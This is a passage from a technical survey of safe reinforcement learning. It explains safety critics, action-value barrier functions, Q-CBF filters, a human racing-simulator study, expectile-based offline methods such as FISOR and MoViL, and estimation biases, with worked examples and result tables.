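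The penalty grows with time to offset the discount. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 and a doomed system has 20 safe steps left at the start of an episode. Those steps earn at most 8.8 after discounting. A fixed penalty of 10 would be discounted to 1.2, so the total could be as high as 7.6 and the system would look safe. The growing penalty is still worth 10 after discounting, so the total is at most −1.2. In theory, doomed states therefore have negative values and safe states have positive ones. The filter keeps the task policy's action if its value is above a threshold, which should be 0, and otherwise takes the action with the highest value.

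This design also makes learning harder. At $\gamma=0.99$, the penalty for a crash at step 200 is about 750, while the reward for a safe step is at most 1. Sue and colleagues have to limit episode length to keep the penalties bounded. The correct value also depends on the time since the episode began, so the state has to include time.

They first tested the filter on a simulated car moving at constant speed, whose shortest route to its goal crossed a forbidden area. The filter raised the share of safe episodes from under 2% to 100%, and the car earned more reward than with the two other methods that were always safe. However, the filter's threshold was chosen by a parameter search and was 67, far above 0.

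The filter then controlled a real robotic limb made of silicone. Four metal coils bend the limb by contracting when an electric current heats them, and they relax only as they cool, which makes the motion hard to model. A fixed sequence of movements would have bent the limb past a limit of 30 degrees, but the filter kept it within that limit.

The critic needed no model during the test, but Sue and colleagues had trained it in a simulator that they fitted to recorded movements. The simulator's typical error was about 15 degrees, half the permitted angle. They had to raise the threshold to 90, which made the filter very cautious. The success was therefore due more to the high threshold than to an accurate boundary at 0.

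### Barrier functions with the action as an input

A screen doesn't need to predict a probability or a distance. It only has to ensure that the actions it accepts keep the system in a safe set. He, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *State-action control barrier functions*, turned this requirement into a definition. A continuous function $Q(s,a)$ is a state-action barrier function for a set of states $S$ if it meets three conditions:

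1. $S$ is not empty and contains no failure states.
2. In every state in $S$, at least one action has $Q(s,a)\ge 0$.
3. From every state in $S$, each action with $Q(s,a)\ge 0$ leads to a state in $S$.

An agent that starts in $S$ and takes only accepted actions therefore never leaves $S$ and never fails. Any barrier function $h$ of the state yields a state-action barrier function, $Q(s,a)=h(f(s,a))$. Many other functions also qualify, because only the sign of $Q$ matters. At (1, 1), for example, values of 7 for braking, 0.2 for coasting and −3 for accelerating would work as well as the true worst margins.

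This freedom allows an engineer to pick a function that is convenient to search. He and colleagues make it quadratic in the action:

$$Q(s,a)=q_1(s)+q_2(s)^\top a-a^\top M(s)\,a.$$

Neural networks, which can be as complicated as necessary, compute the coefficients $q_1$, $q_2$ and $M$ from the state. The matrix $M(s)$ is positive semidefinite, so $a^\top M(s)\,a$ is never negative. For a fixed state, the accepted actions form a convex set, so any weighted average of two accepted actions is also accepted. If the action is a single number, the set is an interval. Finding the accepted action closest to the task policy's choice is then a convex problem, so every local optimum is a global one and computers can solve it quickly.

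He and colleagues tested this on a simulated pendulum between elastic walls, starting it from 551 states near the boundary of the safe set. The table gives their results for a task policy that imitates a planning controller.

| Filter | Safe runs | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 0.02 ms |
| Barrier on states, with a known model | 64% | 2.3 ms |
| Quadratic barrier on states and actions | 70% | 1.0 ms |
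| Quadratic, with a safety allowance | 100% | 0.9 ms |
| Unrestricted network, with a safety allowance | 97% | 2.1 ms |

The quadratic form made the filter more than twice as fast, but most of the gain in safety came from the allowance for learning errors. For this allowance, He and colleagues train the network on a stricter barrier, for which the best action always brings the system at least $\lambda$ inside the boundary, as measured by the barrier's value. They prove that the filter is safe if the network's error never exceeds $\lambda/2$. The unrestricted network did slightly worse than the quadratic one because the solver did not always find the best accepted action.

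But a convex set can't describe every set of safe actions. Suppose a car may swerve left or right around an obstacle but must not go straight. A quadratic barrier that allows both swerves also allows some mixture of them that hits the obstacle, so a safe barrier must reject at least one of the swerves. The pendulum study also used a known model to compute the training labels, although the finished filter didn't need one. The later work on model-free control by He and colleagues, whose training loss appeared above, doesn't need a model for training either.

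### A barrier condition on the action value

Checking only that $Q(s,a)\ge 0$ allows the agent to go right up to the boundary of the safe set. Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025), in *Safety with Agency*, instead require that the worst-margin value not fall too fast. Their constraint, the Q-CBF, is

$$Q(s,a)\ge\beta(V(s)),\qquad V(s)=\max_{a'}Q(s,a'),$$

where $\beta$ is the same kind of function as in the barrier condition on states. If the values are exact, both conditions accept the same actions in safe states, but this one doesn't require predicting the next state. As before, the fallback action always passes in a safe state.

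For the car at (1, 1) with $\beta(r)=r/2$, the state value is 1, so an action needs a value of at least 0.5 to pass. Braking has a value of 1, coasting 0 and accelerating −1, so only braking passes, even though coasting is also safe.

The caution leaves room for error. Coasting takes the car to distance 0 at speed 1, where a single failure to brake means a crash, while braking stops it with one unit to spare. The stricter condition also allows for a larger error in the critic. A filter with a threshold of 0 accepts accelerating at (1, 1) if the critic overestimates its value by 1. If the estimate for braking is right, the Q-CBF filter accepts it only when the overestimate reaches 1.5.

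The drawback is that the car stops at distance 1 and can never move closer, because setting off from (1, 0) has a value of 0 and fails the test. If the task is to park right at the wall, this filter prevents it. The extra room also disappears at the boundary, because the state value at (0, 1) is 0 and the condition there is the same as the plain threshold.

### A test with human drivers

Oh and colleagues tested the Q-CBF on people driving in Assetto Corsa, a realistic racing simulator. The filter had no model of the simulator's dynamics. The critic's inputs were 133 numbers describing the car, the track and the nearest opponent, plus the steering, throttle and brake. The safety margin was the distance to the edge of the track or to the opponent, whichever was smaller. The filter used $\beta(r)=0.7r$ and changed the driver's input as little as the constraint allowed.

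The 83 participants were volunteers from a university. Of these, 29 drove with the Q-CBF filter, 29 drove with a "last-resort" filter, which gives full control to the fallback policy when the state value reaches zero, and 25 drove with no filter. The three groups had similar average driving experience. Everyone drove for five minutes without help, then ten minutes with the assigned filter or none, then five more minutes without help. For the ten-minute session, participants knew only that they might receive assistance.

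Drivers with the Q-CBF filter had almost no failures and left the track significantly less often than unassisted drivers. They also had fewer failures than drivers with the last-resort filter, but the difference was not significant. No two groups differed significantly in collisions with the opponent.

The filters differed most clearly in how they intervened. The Q-CBF filter was active for more of the session than the last-resort filter (30.3% against 19.7%), but it changed the driver's input less on average (0.184 against 0.305). Drivers with the Q-CBF filter felt more in control, found the drive smoother and were more satisfied than those with the last-resort filter. Their ratings of control and smoothness did not differ significantly from those of unassisted drivers.

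This is good evidence that frequent small corrections suit people better than rare large ones. It is weaker evidence for the barrier condition itself, because the last-resort filter intervenes later and also ignores the driver's input when it does.

A separate test with a computer driver varied only the strength of the condition, from $\beta(r)=0$ to $\beta(r)=0.9r$. Stronger conditions made the ride smoother but changed the driver's input more, and the factor of 0.7 gave the best balance. In the final session of the human study, both groups that had used filters drove slower laps than before. They may have come to rely on the help, but the difference from the unassisted group was not significant.

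*Winning a Won Game* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) extended the Q-CBF to tasks in which a robot must reach a goal and stay there. In 1,000 simulated races, the extended filter was as safe as one that only avoids collisions, and it achieved 9.6 lasting overtakes per race, compared with 1.0 for the other filter.

### The price of doing without a model

An action value depends on the action as well as the state, so there are many more combinations of inputs to cover. In the pendulum study, He and colleagues sampled 40 values of each variable. The two state variables alone would give 1,600 combinations, and adding the torque gives 64,000. The increase is less severe for a neural network, which doesn't need a full grid.

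Collecting data on dangerous actions is often the larger burden. In the racing simulator, every restart put the car at a standstill on the track, where almost nothing can go wrong. Oh and colleagues therefore began each training episode with a racing policy that brought the car up to speed. They then had the car take random actions or the actions the critic rated worst, sometimes at full throttle to imitate a driver who misses a braking point. They began collecting the critic's training data only once the car was in trouble. Training took more than three weeks, most of it spent producing these situations, which would not be possible with a real racing car.

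The third drawback is that an acceptable action can be hard to find. When $Q$ is an unrestricted neural network, the accepted actions can form a set of any shape, including several separate pieces, so finding the one closest to the driver's input is a non-convex problem. Oh and colleagues first searched the full range of steering, throttle and brake, but the filter was not safe enough. One likely reason is that a wide search tends to find actions the critic wrongly accepts.

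The filter solves this by considering only actions on the straight line between the driver's input and the fallback action. It checks 2,000 points on the line and picks the accepted one closest to the driver's input. This may not be the smallest possible correction, but every candidate mixes the driver's input with an action from a policy trained for safety.

### A small risk taken many times

The most serious mistake in using a safety critic is to screen a new policy with the critic of an older one. The risks then add up unnoticed, as they did earlier with values that assumed the safest behavior after each action. Suppose the old policy is perfectly safe, and each of 20 steps offers a shortcut with a 5% risk of failure. The critic gives the shortcut a value of 0.05, so it passes a 5% limit every time, but a new policy that always takes it fails with probability

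$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 0.64.$$

The total risk of the new policy is the old policy's risk plus the sum of the advantages of the actions taken, each weighted by the probability of getting that far:

$$0+\sum_{t=0}^{19}0.95^t\times 0.05\approx 0.64.$$

The screen limits each term of this sum but not the sum itself.

One remedy is to divide the limit among the steps. With 20 steps and a total limit of 5%, each action may add up to 0.25%, and by the union bound the total stays within 5%. Bharadhwaj and colleagues include the factor $1-\gamma$ in their limit for this purpose. But the agent then can't take the shortcut even once, although a single use would respect the overall limit.

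Bharadhwaj and colleagues also restrict how much the policy may change in each update, so that the old critic remains roughly valid. Their bound on the new policy's failure probability contains the term

$$\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\delta$ limits the change in the policy and $\epsilon_C$ is the largest average advantage, positive or negative, of the new policy's actions in any state. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.01$, the term is about $1{,}400\,\epsilon_C$. It exceeds 1 unless $\epsilon_C$ is below about 0.0007, so the bound says little about most realistic updates unless the critic's deliberate overestimation offsets the term.

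Srinivasan and colleagues instead train the critic on the screened policy, so that its values include the risks the agent will take later. This solves the problem in the example if the critic's input includes the number of steps remaining. On the last step, the shortcut has a value of 0.05 and passes the screen. One step earlier, its value is $1-0.95^2$, or about 0.098, because the agent will take the shortcut again on the last step. The screen therefore rejects the shortcut on every step before the last, and the total risk is exactly 5%.

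If the critic's input doesn't include the time remaining, there may be no consistent estimate of the shortcut's risk. When the screen accepts the shortcut, the agent keeps taking it, and the true risk is far above the limit. After the critic learns this, the screen rejects the shortcut everywhere. The agent then never takes it, so the risk of a single use is 5% again, and the screen accepts it under the next critic. Training can alternate between accepting and rejecting the shortcut.

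Exact worst-margin filters avoid this trap when each action has one definite outcome, because every accepted action leaves the agent with another safe one.

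## Converting between state values and action values

Safety methods often require converting between state values and action values. A filter built on state values has to compare actions, and a learner that stores action values needs the safety value of the next state to compute a training target. Converting $V$ to $Q$, which is called lifting, requires knowing where actions lead. Converting $Q$ to $V$ requires choosing among actions, which is hard when there are infinitely many and error-prone when their values are estimates.

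### Looking one step ahead

The lifting formulas for expected cost and for the worst margin are

$$Q_c(s,a)=c(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V_c(s')]\qquad\text{and}\qquad Q_g(s,a)=\min\{g(s),\,V_g(s')\},$$

where $s'$ is the next state. The second formula assumes that each action has one definite outcome.

Lifting a policy's own value gives that policy's action value, and lifting the best achievable value gives the best achievable action value.

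Converting a best achievable state value $V$ to action values, and then taking the value of the best action in each state, applies the recursive equation once. This leaves an exact $V$ unchanged but may improve a wrong one. In the car example, a single update turned the car's distance to the wall into its true worst margin.

The worst-margin formula also extends to an adversary, such as gusts of wind that always blow the wrong way. Oh and colleagues add the disturbance $w$ as a third input:

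$$Q(s,a,w)=\min\{g(s),\,V(f(s,a,w))\},\qquad V(s)=\max_a\min_w Q(s,a,w).$$

The learned function then has to cover every disturbance as well as every action.

### Lifting a barrier function

He and colleagues prove that lifting a barrier function gives a state-action barrier function with the same safe set. Let $h$ be a barrier function that never exceeds the safety margin $g$. Suppose that in every state with $h(s)\ge 0$, some action keeps the next value at or above $\rho h(s)$, where $0<\rho\le 1$. The lifted function is

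$$Q(s,a)=\min\Big\{g(s),\,\frac{1}{\rho}h(f(s,a))\Big\}.$$

If $h(s)\ge 0$, the margin is at least $h(s)$ and so cannot be negative. The action that meets the barrier condition has $h(f(s,a))/\rho\ge h(s)\ge 0$, so at least one action has $Q\ge 0$. Conversely, any action with $Q\ge 0$ has $h(f(s,a))\ge 0$, so the next state is in the safe set.

This conversion preserves the safe set but not the limit on how fast the car may approach the wall. At (3, 1) with $\rho=1/2$, accelerating violates the barrier condition, but the lifted value of accelerating is $\min\{3,0\}=0$, which satisfies the test $Q\ge 0$.

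Keeping the limit takes a higher threshold, and the Q-CBF provides one. Oh and colleagues prove that, for the exact worst-margin value, the conditions

$$Q(s,a)\ge\beta(V(s))\qquad\text{and}\qquad V(f(s,a))\ge\beta(V(s))$$

accept the same actions everywhere in the maximal safe set. The proof has two halves.

- Suppose the condition on $Q$ holds. Since $Q$ is the smaller of $g(s)$ and $V(f(s,a))$, the next value is at least $Q$, and the condition on the next state holds too.
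- Suppose the condition on the next state holds. The worst margin from now on cannot exceed the present margin, so $g(s)\ge V(s)$. In the safe set $V(s)\ge 0$, and $\beta(r)\le r$ there, so $V(s)\ge\beta(V(s))$. Both terms of the minimum are therefore at least $\beta(V(s))$, and so is $Q$.

With disturbances, the same argument works for each disturbance separately.

The second half can fail outside the safe set. Suppose a machine is 2 degrees too hot and can cool by 1 degree per step. Its worst margin is −2, which rises to −1 after one step of cooling. Extending $\beta(r)=r/2$ to negative numbers gives a threshold of −1. Cooling meets the condition on the next state, but its action value is $\min\{-2,-1\}=-2$, so it fails the Q-CBF condition, as does every other action. A system that has to recover from violations therefore needs a different rule outside the safe set.

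### Lifting from recorded transitions

With a model, a computer can lift $V$ whenever the controller needs it. Without one, recorded transitions can take the model's place, because each of them already contains a next state. He and colleagues describe the procedure for an engineer who has a barrier function but doesn't know the dynamics:

1. Collect transitions $(s,a,s')$ across the states and actions of interest.
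2. Label each pair $(s,a)$ with the lifted value, using the recorded $s'$ in place of $f(s,a)$.
3. Fit a network to the labels by minimizing the squared error.

This is ordinary regression. The labels come from a fixed $V$, so they don't change as the network learns, and there is no recursive equation whose false solutions the network could learn. He et al. call this approach the most sample-efficient of their methods.

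The difficulty is obtaining the barrier. In adaptive cruise control, for example, an engineer can write a barrier by hand from the distance between two cars. But a valid barrier has to allow for braking distance, so some knowledge of the dynamics goes into $V$ even when the filter needs no model to predict the next state.

### From action values to state values

A policy's own state value is the average of the action values, weighted by the policy's probabilities. The best achievable state value is the value of the safest action. Both are trivial to calculate with three actions, but with continuous actions the safest one may be hard to find.

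The simplest approach is to draw candidate actions at random and keep the best. If 5% of the draws are safe, 90 draws give a 99% chance of including a safe one. The number of draws needed grows quickly with the number of motors. If a robot has 12 motors and each must be in the correct half of its range, only one in 4,096 uniformly random actions is safe, and a 99% chance of including a safe one takes about 19,000 draws.

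Training a fallback actor avoids the search over actions. This second network learns to output the action with the highest safety value, so the state value is approximately $Q(s,\pi_{\text{safe}}(s))$. Oh and colleagues train such an actor for their four-legged robot, along with a network that chooses the most harmful push. The disturbance network learns faster, so it stays close to the worst response to the current controller.

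A safety filter also evaluates actions that the fallback actor would never take, and a disturbance network trained only against that actor might not learn to exploit them. Oh and colleagues therefore train another disturbance network against controllers saved from several training runs.

The state value comes out too low if the fallback actor misses the safest action, and too high if the disturbance network misses the worst push. An overestimate is dangerous, but an underestimate can also make the filter less cautious, because $V$ sets the threshold in the Q-CBF. At (1, 1), for example, a fallback actor that proposes coasting gives a state value of 0 instead of 1. With $\beta(r)=r/2$, the threshold then falls from 0.5 to 0, and the filter accepts coasting, which it would otherwise reject.

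### Expectile regression and FISOR

When the agent has only a fixed log, both approaches share a weakness. They evaluate actions that may not be in the log, where the network's output is an extrapolation, and they favor whichever action the network overrates most. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, found a way to estimate the best value using recorded actions only. They use an expectile, which for a random quantity $X$ is the number $m$ that minimizes

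$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,|\tau-\mathbf{1}(X<m)|\,(X-m)^2\big].$$

At $\tau=0.5$, $m$ is the ordinary mean. At $\tau=0.9$, squared errors for outcomes above $m$ count nine times as much as those for outcomes below it, so $m$ moves up. Kostrikov and colleagues prove that $m$ approaches the largest possible outcome as $\tau$ approaches 1.

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, applied this to worst margins. Their method, FISOR, trains two networks on recorded transitions. With larger values meaning safer, the losses are

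$$L_V=\mathbb{E}\big[\,|\tau-\mathbf{1}(Q(s,a)<V(s))|\,(Q(s,a)-V(s))^2\big],$$

$$L_Q=\mathbb{E}\big[\big((1-\gamma)g(s)+\gamma\min\{g(s),V(s')\}-Q(s,a)\big)^2\big].$$

The first loss trains $V$ from $Q$, and the second trains $Q$ from $V$ with the usual discount. Neither loss evaluates actions missing from the logged data.

Fitting $Q$ by ordinary squared error averages over the random outcomes of each action, so the expectile used to fit $V$ then compares only the actions. Kostrikov and colleagues explain that dropping $V$ and fitting the expectile directly to the outcomes of recorded transitions fails when outcomes are random, because a very good outcome may come from a lucky transition rather than a good action. For example, if braking on ice works one time in ten, a high expectile of the outcomes would make the ice look safe.

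The expectile is still below the true maximum, and the difference can matter. In the car example, suppose the log contains each action equally often and the action values are exact.

| State (d, v) | Q: brake, coast, accelerate | Mean | Expectile, $\tau=0.9$ | Expectile, $\tau=0.99$ | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1, 0, −1 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 1 |
| (1, 2) | 0, −1, −1 | −0.67 | −0.18 | −0.02 | 0 |

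At (1, 2) the expectile is negative for both settings, so a threshold of zero rejects the state even though braking there is safe. The error grows as the safe action becomes rarer in the data. If only 1% of the recorded actions at (1, 2) were braking, the expectile at $\tau=0.9$ would be −0.92.

The scale of the margin also matters, because a large penalty for violations makes the learned safe set much smaller than the one the data could support. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) follows Zheng and colleagues in using a margin of 1 for acceptable states and −25 for violations. Suppose that in some state each recorded action either keeps the agent safe for good or leads straight to a violation. If we ignore the discount, the expectile at $\tau=0.9$ is then positive only if at least 74% of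 the recorded actions are safe.

Zheng and colleagues used $\tau=0.9$ on 26 tasks from DSRL, a benchmark of recorded data for safe learning. At each step, FISOR draws 16 candidate actions from a generative model trained on the recorded data and takes the one with the best safety value. It was the only one of seven methods to stay within the cost limit on every task, but this caution lowered its reward. On the eight tasks with simple simulated robots, its normalized reward averaged 0.39, compared with 0.72 for plain imitation of the data, which incurred about ten times the allowed cost.

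They also replaced the worst-margin value with an ordinary cost value, to see which one identifies the safe set better. The change lowered the reward on all eight of those tasks and raised the cost on six. The exact expected cost in a safe state is 0, the lowest value it can take, so any small positive error makes the state look unsafe. The worst margin is well above zero in the interior of the safe set, so a small error there doesn't make a state look unsafe.

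FISOR learns $V$ and $Q$ as separate networks, so the two can be inconsistent. A state can have a negative value while one of its recorded actions has a positive value, which is impossible if $V$ is the maximum of $Q$. Keswani and colleagues exclude such transitions when they train the policy.

### The lowest of several noisy estimates

Taking the best action value causes trouble even when the data cover every action. Suppose ten actions each have a true risk of 0.3, and a critic estimates each risk with an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. Every estimate is right on average. But the lowest of ten standard normal numbers averages −1.54, so the lowest estimate averages

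$$0.3-1.54\times 0.1\approx 0.15.$$

The state appears half as risky as it is, so it would usually pass a limit of 0.2 even though none of its actions does. With 100 actions, the lowest estimate averages about 0.05. Sampling more candidate actions therefore makes the agent less likely to miss a safe action but more likely to pick one whose risk the critic underestimates. Averaging over a fixed policy avoids this problem because it does not favor estimates that happen to be low.

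*Ensemble Bootstrapping for Q-Learning* (2021) discusses the same effect for rewards, where the largest of several unbiased estimates is too high on average. A standard remedy is to choose the action with one estimator and evaluate it with a second, independent one. In the example, the second estimate averages 0.3, which is correct. When the actions have different risks, the first estimator sometimes picks a riskier action, so the result overstates the lowest achievable risk, which is better for a safety value than understating it.

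*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) describes how an underestimated cost also becomes part of the target for earlier states and actions, so the error accumulates backward. It argues that underestimating costs does more harm than overestimating rewards, because it makes a high-reward action that breaks the constraint look safe. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) measured the effect in a standard algorithm with a weight on cost and found severe underestimation and poor constraint satisfaction.

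That paper replaces the cost estimate with an upper confidence bound, the estimate plus an allowance for uncertainty. In the example, an allowance of 1.54 standard deviations cancels the bias for ten actions, but 100 actions would need 2.5. Keswani and colleagues train two safety critics and use the more pessimistic value for each action. If the two critics' errors were independent, this would raise the lowest estimate in the example from 0.15 to about 0.23, which is still too low. Critics trained on the same data tend to share errors, so the actual gain is probably smaller.

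Methods can also overcorrect. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) compared predicted costs with recorded ones on simulated navigation tasks. The bias of its own method, which mixes quantiles of the predicted cost, shrank to about zero during training. The other off-policy methods were either too cautious or unstable.

### Where lifting fails under chance

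Suppose the margin is 1 now, and the worst margin in the future will be 0 or 4 with equal probability. The worst margin overall is then 0 or 1, which averages 0.5. But lifting the average future value gives

$$\min\{1,\,(0+4)/2\}=\min\{1,2\}=1.$$

The minimum of an average is never lower than the average of the minimums, so this error can only make the future look safer than it is. It can also change a decision. An action whose worst margin is certain to be 0.8 is better than this gamble, but its lifted value is lower.

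Taking the minimum before averaging, as in $\mathbb{E}[\min\{g(s),V(s')\}]$, solves only part of the problem. If the next state already determines whether the worst future margin is 0 or 4, the result is the correct 0.5. If chance determines this one step later, the next state has a value of 2 and the result is again 1. The conversion from $Q$ to $V$ is unaffected. If the action values are correct expected worst margins, their average under the policy is correct too.

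The same mistake also appeared in work on a related problem, where an agent tries to maximize the largest reward in an episode. *To the Max* (Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt, 2024) reports that the first learning rule for this problem, from 2006, wrongly swapped the maximum and the expectation. *Maximum Reward Formulation In Reinforcement Learning* (2020) corrected that step, but its method learns values that still differ from the expected maximum when outcomes are random.

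In an example from Veviurko and colleagues, an agent first receives a reward of 6. It then receives 12 or 0 with equal probability under one policy, and 9 or 7 with equal probability under another. The largest reward averages 9 under the first policy and 8 under the second, so the first is better. But the recursion takes the larger of 6 and the average later reward, which gives the first policy a value of 6 and the second a value of 8, so it ranks the second higher. They add that the worst-margin methods of Fisac and colleagues and of Yu and colleagues are also limited in this way, and are valid only for deterministic environments and policies.

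Several safety values escape the problem:

- Expected cost does, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages.
- The probability of failure does, because its recursion only averages the next state's probabilities until a failure occurs.
- The worst margin under the worst disturbance does, because one minimum can move inside another without changing the result.
- The binary label that gives a pair $-\infty$ if it carries any chance of damage does, because no average can hide $-\infty$.

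Fitting $Q$ to recorded transitions needs care when $Q$ should represent the worst case, because squared-error regression estimates the average. If braking on ice leads to a state with value 3 nine times in ten and to a state with value −1 otherwise, the regression gives 2.6, although the worst case is −1.

To get the expected worst margin right, the agent has to remember the smallest margin so far. Call it $y$, and let $V^\pi(s,y)$ be the expected value of the smaller of $y$ and the worst margin from now on. Then

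$$V^\pi(s,y)=\mathbb{E}\big[V^\pi(s',\min\{y,g(s)\})\big].$$

This recursion only averages, so the order of minimum and average no longer matters. In the example, $y$ becomes 1 after the first step. The two futures then give 0 and 1, which average to 0.5. Veviurko and colleagues prove that a discounted version for maximum rewards is a contraction and works with random outcomes.

The extra input makes the function harder to learn, and it can change what the agent should do. If a car has already passed within 0.2 of a wall, passing another wall at 0.3 does not lower its worst margin, so a policy chosen only to maximize the worst margin need not avoid the second wall any more widely.

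Even a correct average may be the wrong quantity to constrain. If the worst future margin is −1 or 5 with equal chances and the present margin is 1, the expected worst margin, counting the present, is 0. That meets a threshold of zero, although half the runs fail. *On Optimizing the Conditional Value-at-Risk of a Maximum Cost* (2021) also tracks the running extreme, but averages over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes. For the worst half, that average is −1 here, which is below the threshold.

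### Counting the safe actions

The graded measure in *A Learnable Safety Measure* converts actions to states by counting the safe actions instead of taking the best one. For a system with definite outcomes, its state score $\Lambda(s)$ is the number of actions that lead back into the maximal safe set, or their volume if actions are continuous. The action score is the state score one step later:

$$\Lambda_Q(s,a)=\Lambda(f(s,a)).$$

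To go back, one counts the actions in a state with $\Lambda_Q(s,a)>0$.

At (1, 1), braking leads to (1, 0), where all three actions are safe, so it scores 3. Coasting leads to (0, 1), where only braking is safe, so it scores 1. Accelerating scores 0. The measure ranks braking highest because it leaves the driver more room for mistakes afterward. The paper suggests keeping the score above some level $\lambda$ when disturbances are likely.

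However, a level above zero does not guarantee that the agent can stay at that level. A state may have two safe actions that both lead to a state with only one safe action. The score also depends on how the designer defines the actions. Adding a second brake pedal that works exactly like the first would raise the score of (1, 2) from 1 to 2 without making the car any safer.

The measure can be learned without a model of the dynamics. The paper uses a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives an estimate and its uncertainty for every state-action pair. The algorithm counts safe actions using a low confidence threshold, because a safe action wrongly scored as 0 might never have its score corrected. When it acts, it uses a higher threshold to avoid failures, and explores by choosing the most uncertain action that meets this threshold. After a failure it records a score of 0, and otherwise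 it records its current count of safe actions in the next state.

In finite problems, randomly sampling all state-action pairs indefinitely drives the scores of unsafe pairs to 0. If the scores are initialized optimistically, the remaining scores then converge too. The version with two thresholds has fewer failures but lacks this guarantee.

### Monotone Viability Learning

Wang and Zhang's Monotone Viability Learning (MoViL), published in November 2026, also relies on the share of safe actions in a state, but it measures that share in a fixed log. It learns the shrinking sets described earlier, in which set $k$ contains the states from which the agent can stay safe for $k$ more steps. Wang and Zhang train one state classifier for each set:

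1. Label a recorded transition 1 if it caused no violation and its next state belongs to the previous set. Otherwise label it 0.
2. Train a network to predict the label from the state alone, giving a weight of $\tau=0.995$ to the positive labels and 0.005 to the negative ones.
3. Keep a state if the estimated share of positive labels there is at least 0.1.
4. Repeat until the share of held-out states that pass stops changing.

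If a fraction $p$ of the labels in a state are positive, the ideal output of the network is

$$\frac{\tau p}{\tau p+(1-\tau)(1-p)}.$$

At (1, 2), where $p$ was 1/3 in the earlier example, the output is 0.99. If no recorded action is safe, the output is 0. As $\tau$ approaches 1, the output approaches 1 for any positive $p$, so it comes to indicate whether a safe action exists.

A threshold on this output would depend on $\tau$, so Wang and Zhang convert the output back into an estimate of $p$, using separate data to correct any overall bias. The weight then affects only how closely the network fits the positive labels, and the threshold of 0.1 determines which states stay.

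Removing a safe state by mistake is worse than keeping an unsafe one. The method can still remove an unsafe state later, but it never restores a removed state, and the missing state can cause it to remove others that lead there. The method therefore keeps a recorded state in set $k$, whatever the classifier predicts, if at least $k$ steps without a violation followed it in the log.

Wang and Zhang prove that if outcomes are deterministic and the estimates of $p$ are accurate enough, the learned sets never include a state outside the true sets and never lose a state with enough recorded support. The assumption of deterministic outcomes matters because the labels mix the choice of action with luck, a problem Kostrikov and colleagues avoided by averaging first. For example, on an icy patch where every action works half the time, $p$ is 1/2 and the state stays in the set, although no action there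 is reliably safe.

The action certifier makes up for some of this. Its two networks take the state and action and predict whether the next state will be in the second-to-last set. An action passes if the lower of the two predictions is at least 0.99. On the icy patch, every action would fail. This is lifting from recorded transitions, applied to a yes-or-no value. Because the target is a probability, averaging over random outcomes does no harm.

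The agent's usual policy imitates the highest-reward fifth of the recorded low-cost trajectories. If the certifier rejects the policy's action, a cost critic compares that action with nine random variations of it and picks the one with the lowest predicted cost. The certifier does not check the critic's choice, which can be the rejected action again.

Wang and Zhang first tested the state classifiers on a Dubins car, a simulated vehicle that moves at constant speed and can only steer. The car had to avoid a round obstacle. The log had 200,000 transitions. A fine grid computation gave the correct safe set. They compared MoViL with FISOR and with FVI, a method that uses the known dynamics. In the table, overlap is the number of states in both the learned and the correct set divided by the number in either.

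| Method | Overlap | Unsafe states called safe | Safe states called unsafe | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoViL | 99.34% | 0.42% | 0.62% | 46 s |
| FISOR | 94.48% | 0.00% | 5.52% | 84 s |
| FVI | 99.07% | 0.21% | 0.91% | 2,985 s |

MoViL gave the most accurate set overall and took the least time. But FISOR never classified an unsafe state as safe, and for a safety filter that error is more serious than classifying a safe state as unsafe. Wang and Zhang attribute FISOR's caution to a zero threshold that does not match the boundary of the true safe set. The discount cannot be the reason, because it makes values too high. The expectile is a more likely cause, since it lowers a state's value whenever the log contains unsafe actions there.

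They then tested the whole method on 17 DSRL tasks, eight with simple robots and nine in simulated traffic. Each result is an average over three training runs with 20 test episodes each. The table shows MoViL and four of the six methods it was compared with. The cost limit is 1.

| Method | Robots: reward | Robots: cost | Driving: reward | Driving: cost | Tasks within limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
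| CDT | 0.73 | 1.41 | 0.44 | 1.18 | 6 |
| LSPC | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 1.09 | 9 |
| FISOR | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 16 |
| GSCO | 0.52 | 0.07 | 0.42 | 0.15 | 17 |
| MoViL | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.03 | 17 |

Only MoViL and GSCO met the limit on every task. GSCO uses a generative model to keep the policy close to the recorded behavior. MoViL earned more reward than GSCO on 14 tasks, the same on one and less on two. FISOR exceeded the limit only on an easy driving task with dense traffic, where its normalized cost was 1.26. Zheng and colleagues measured 0.25 on that task with a limit half as high, so results for the same method can differ greatly between studies.

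Much of MoViL's reward comes from imitating good trajectories. On the eight robot tasks, the imitation policy alone earned the highest reward of the versions tested, but its average cost was close to the limit. Always taking the candidate with the lowest predicted cost reduced the cost but also reduced the reward a lot. The full method had the lowest cost of the three, so the certifier lowers cost further than the cost critic could alone. Leaving out the protection for states with a safe recorded future raised the cost and lowered the reward. Training the classifiers and the certifier on a quarter of the data made little difference on the three tasks where Wang and Zhang tried it.

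## Training a policy under each kind of safety value

A safety filter corrects unsafe actions one at a time, but the policy may keep proposing them. Training can change the policy itself. A trained policy picks its own actions without lookahead, so the safety value only has to guide changes to the policy. State values are therefore more useful in training than in filters.

### Cost advantages from a state value

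On-policy methods run the current policy, update it with the resulting data and then discard the data. For each action taken, they estimate the cost advantage, the action's cost relative to the policy's average. A learned state value $V_c$ is enough for this, because the recorded transition already contains the next state:

$$\delta_t=c_t+\gamma V_c(s_{t+1})-V_c(s_t).$$

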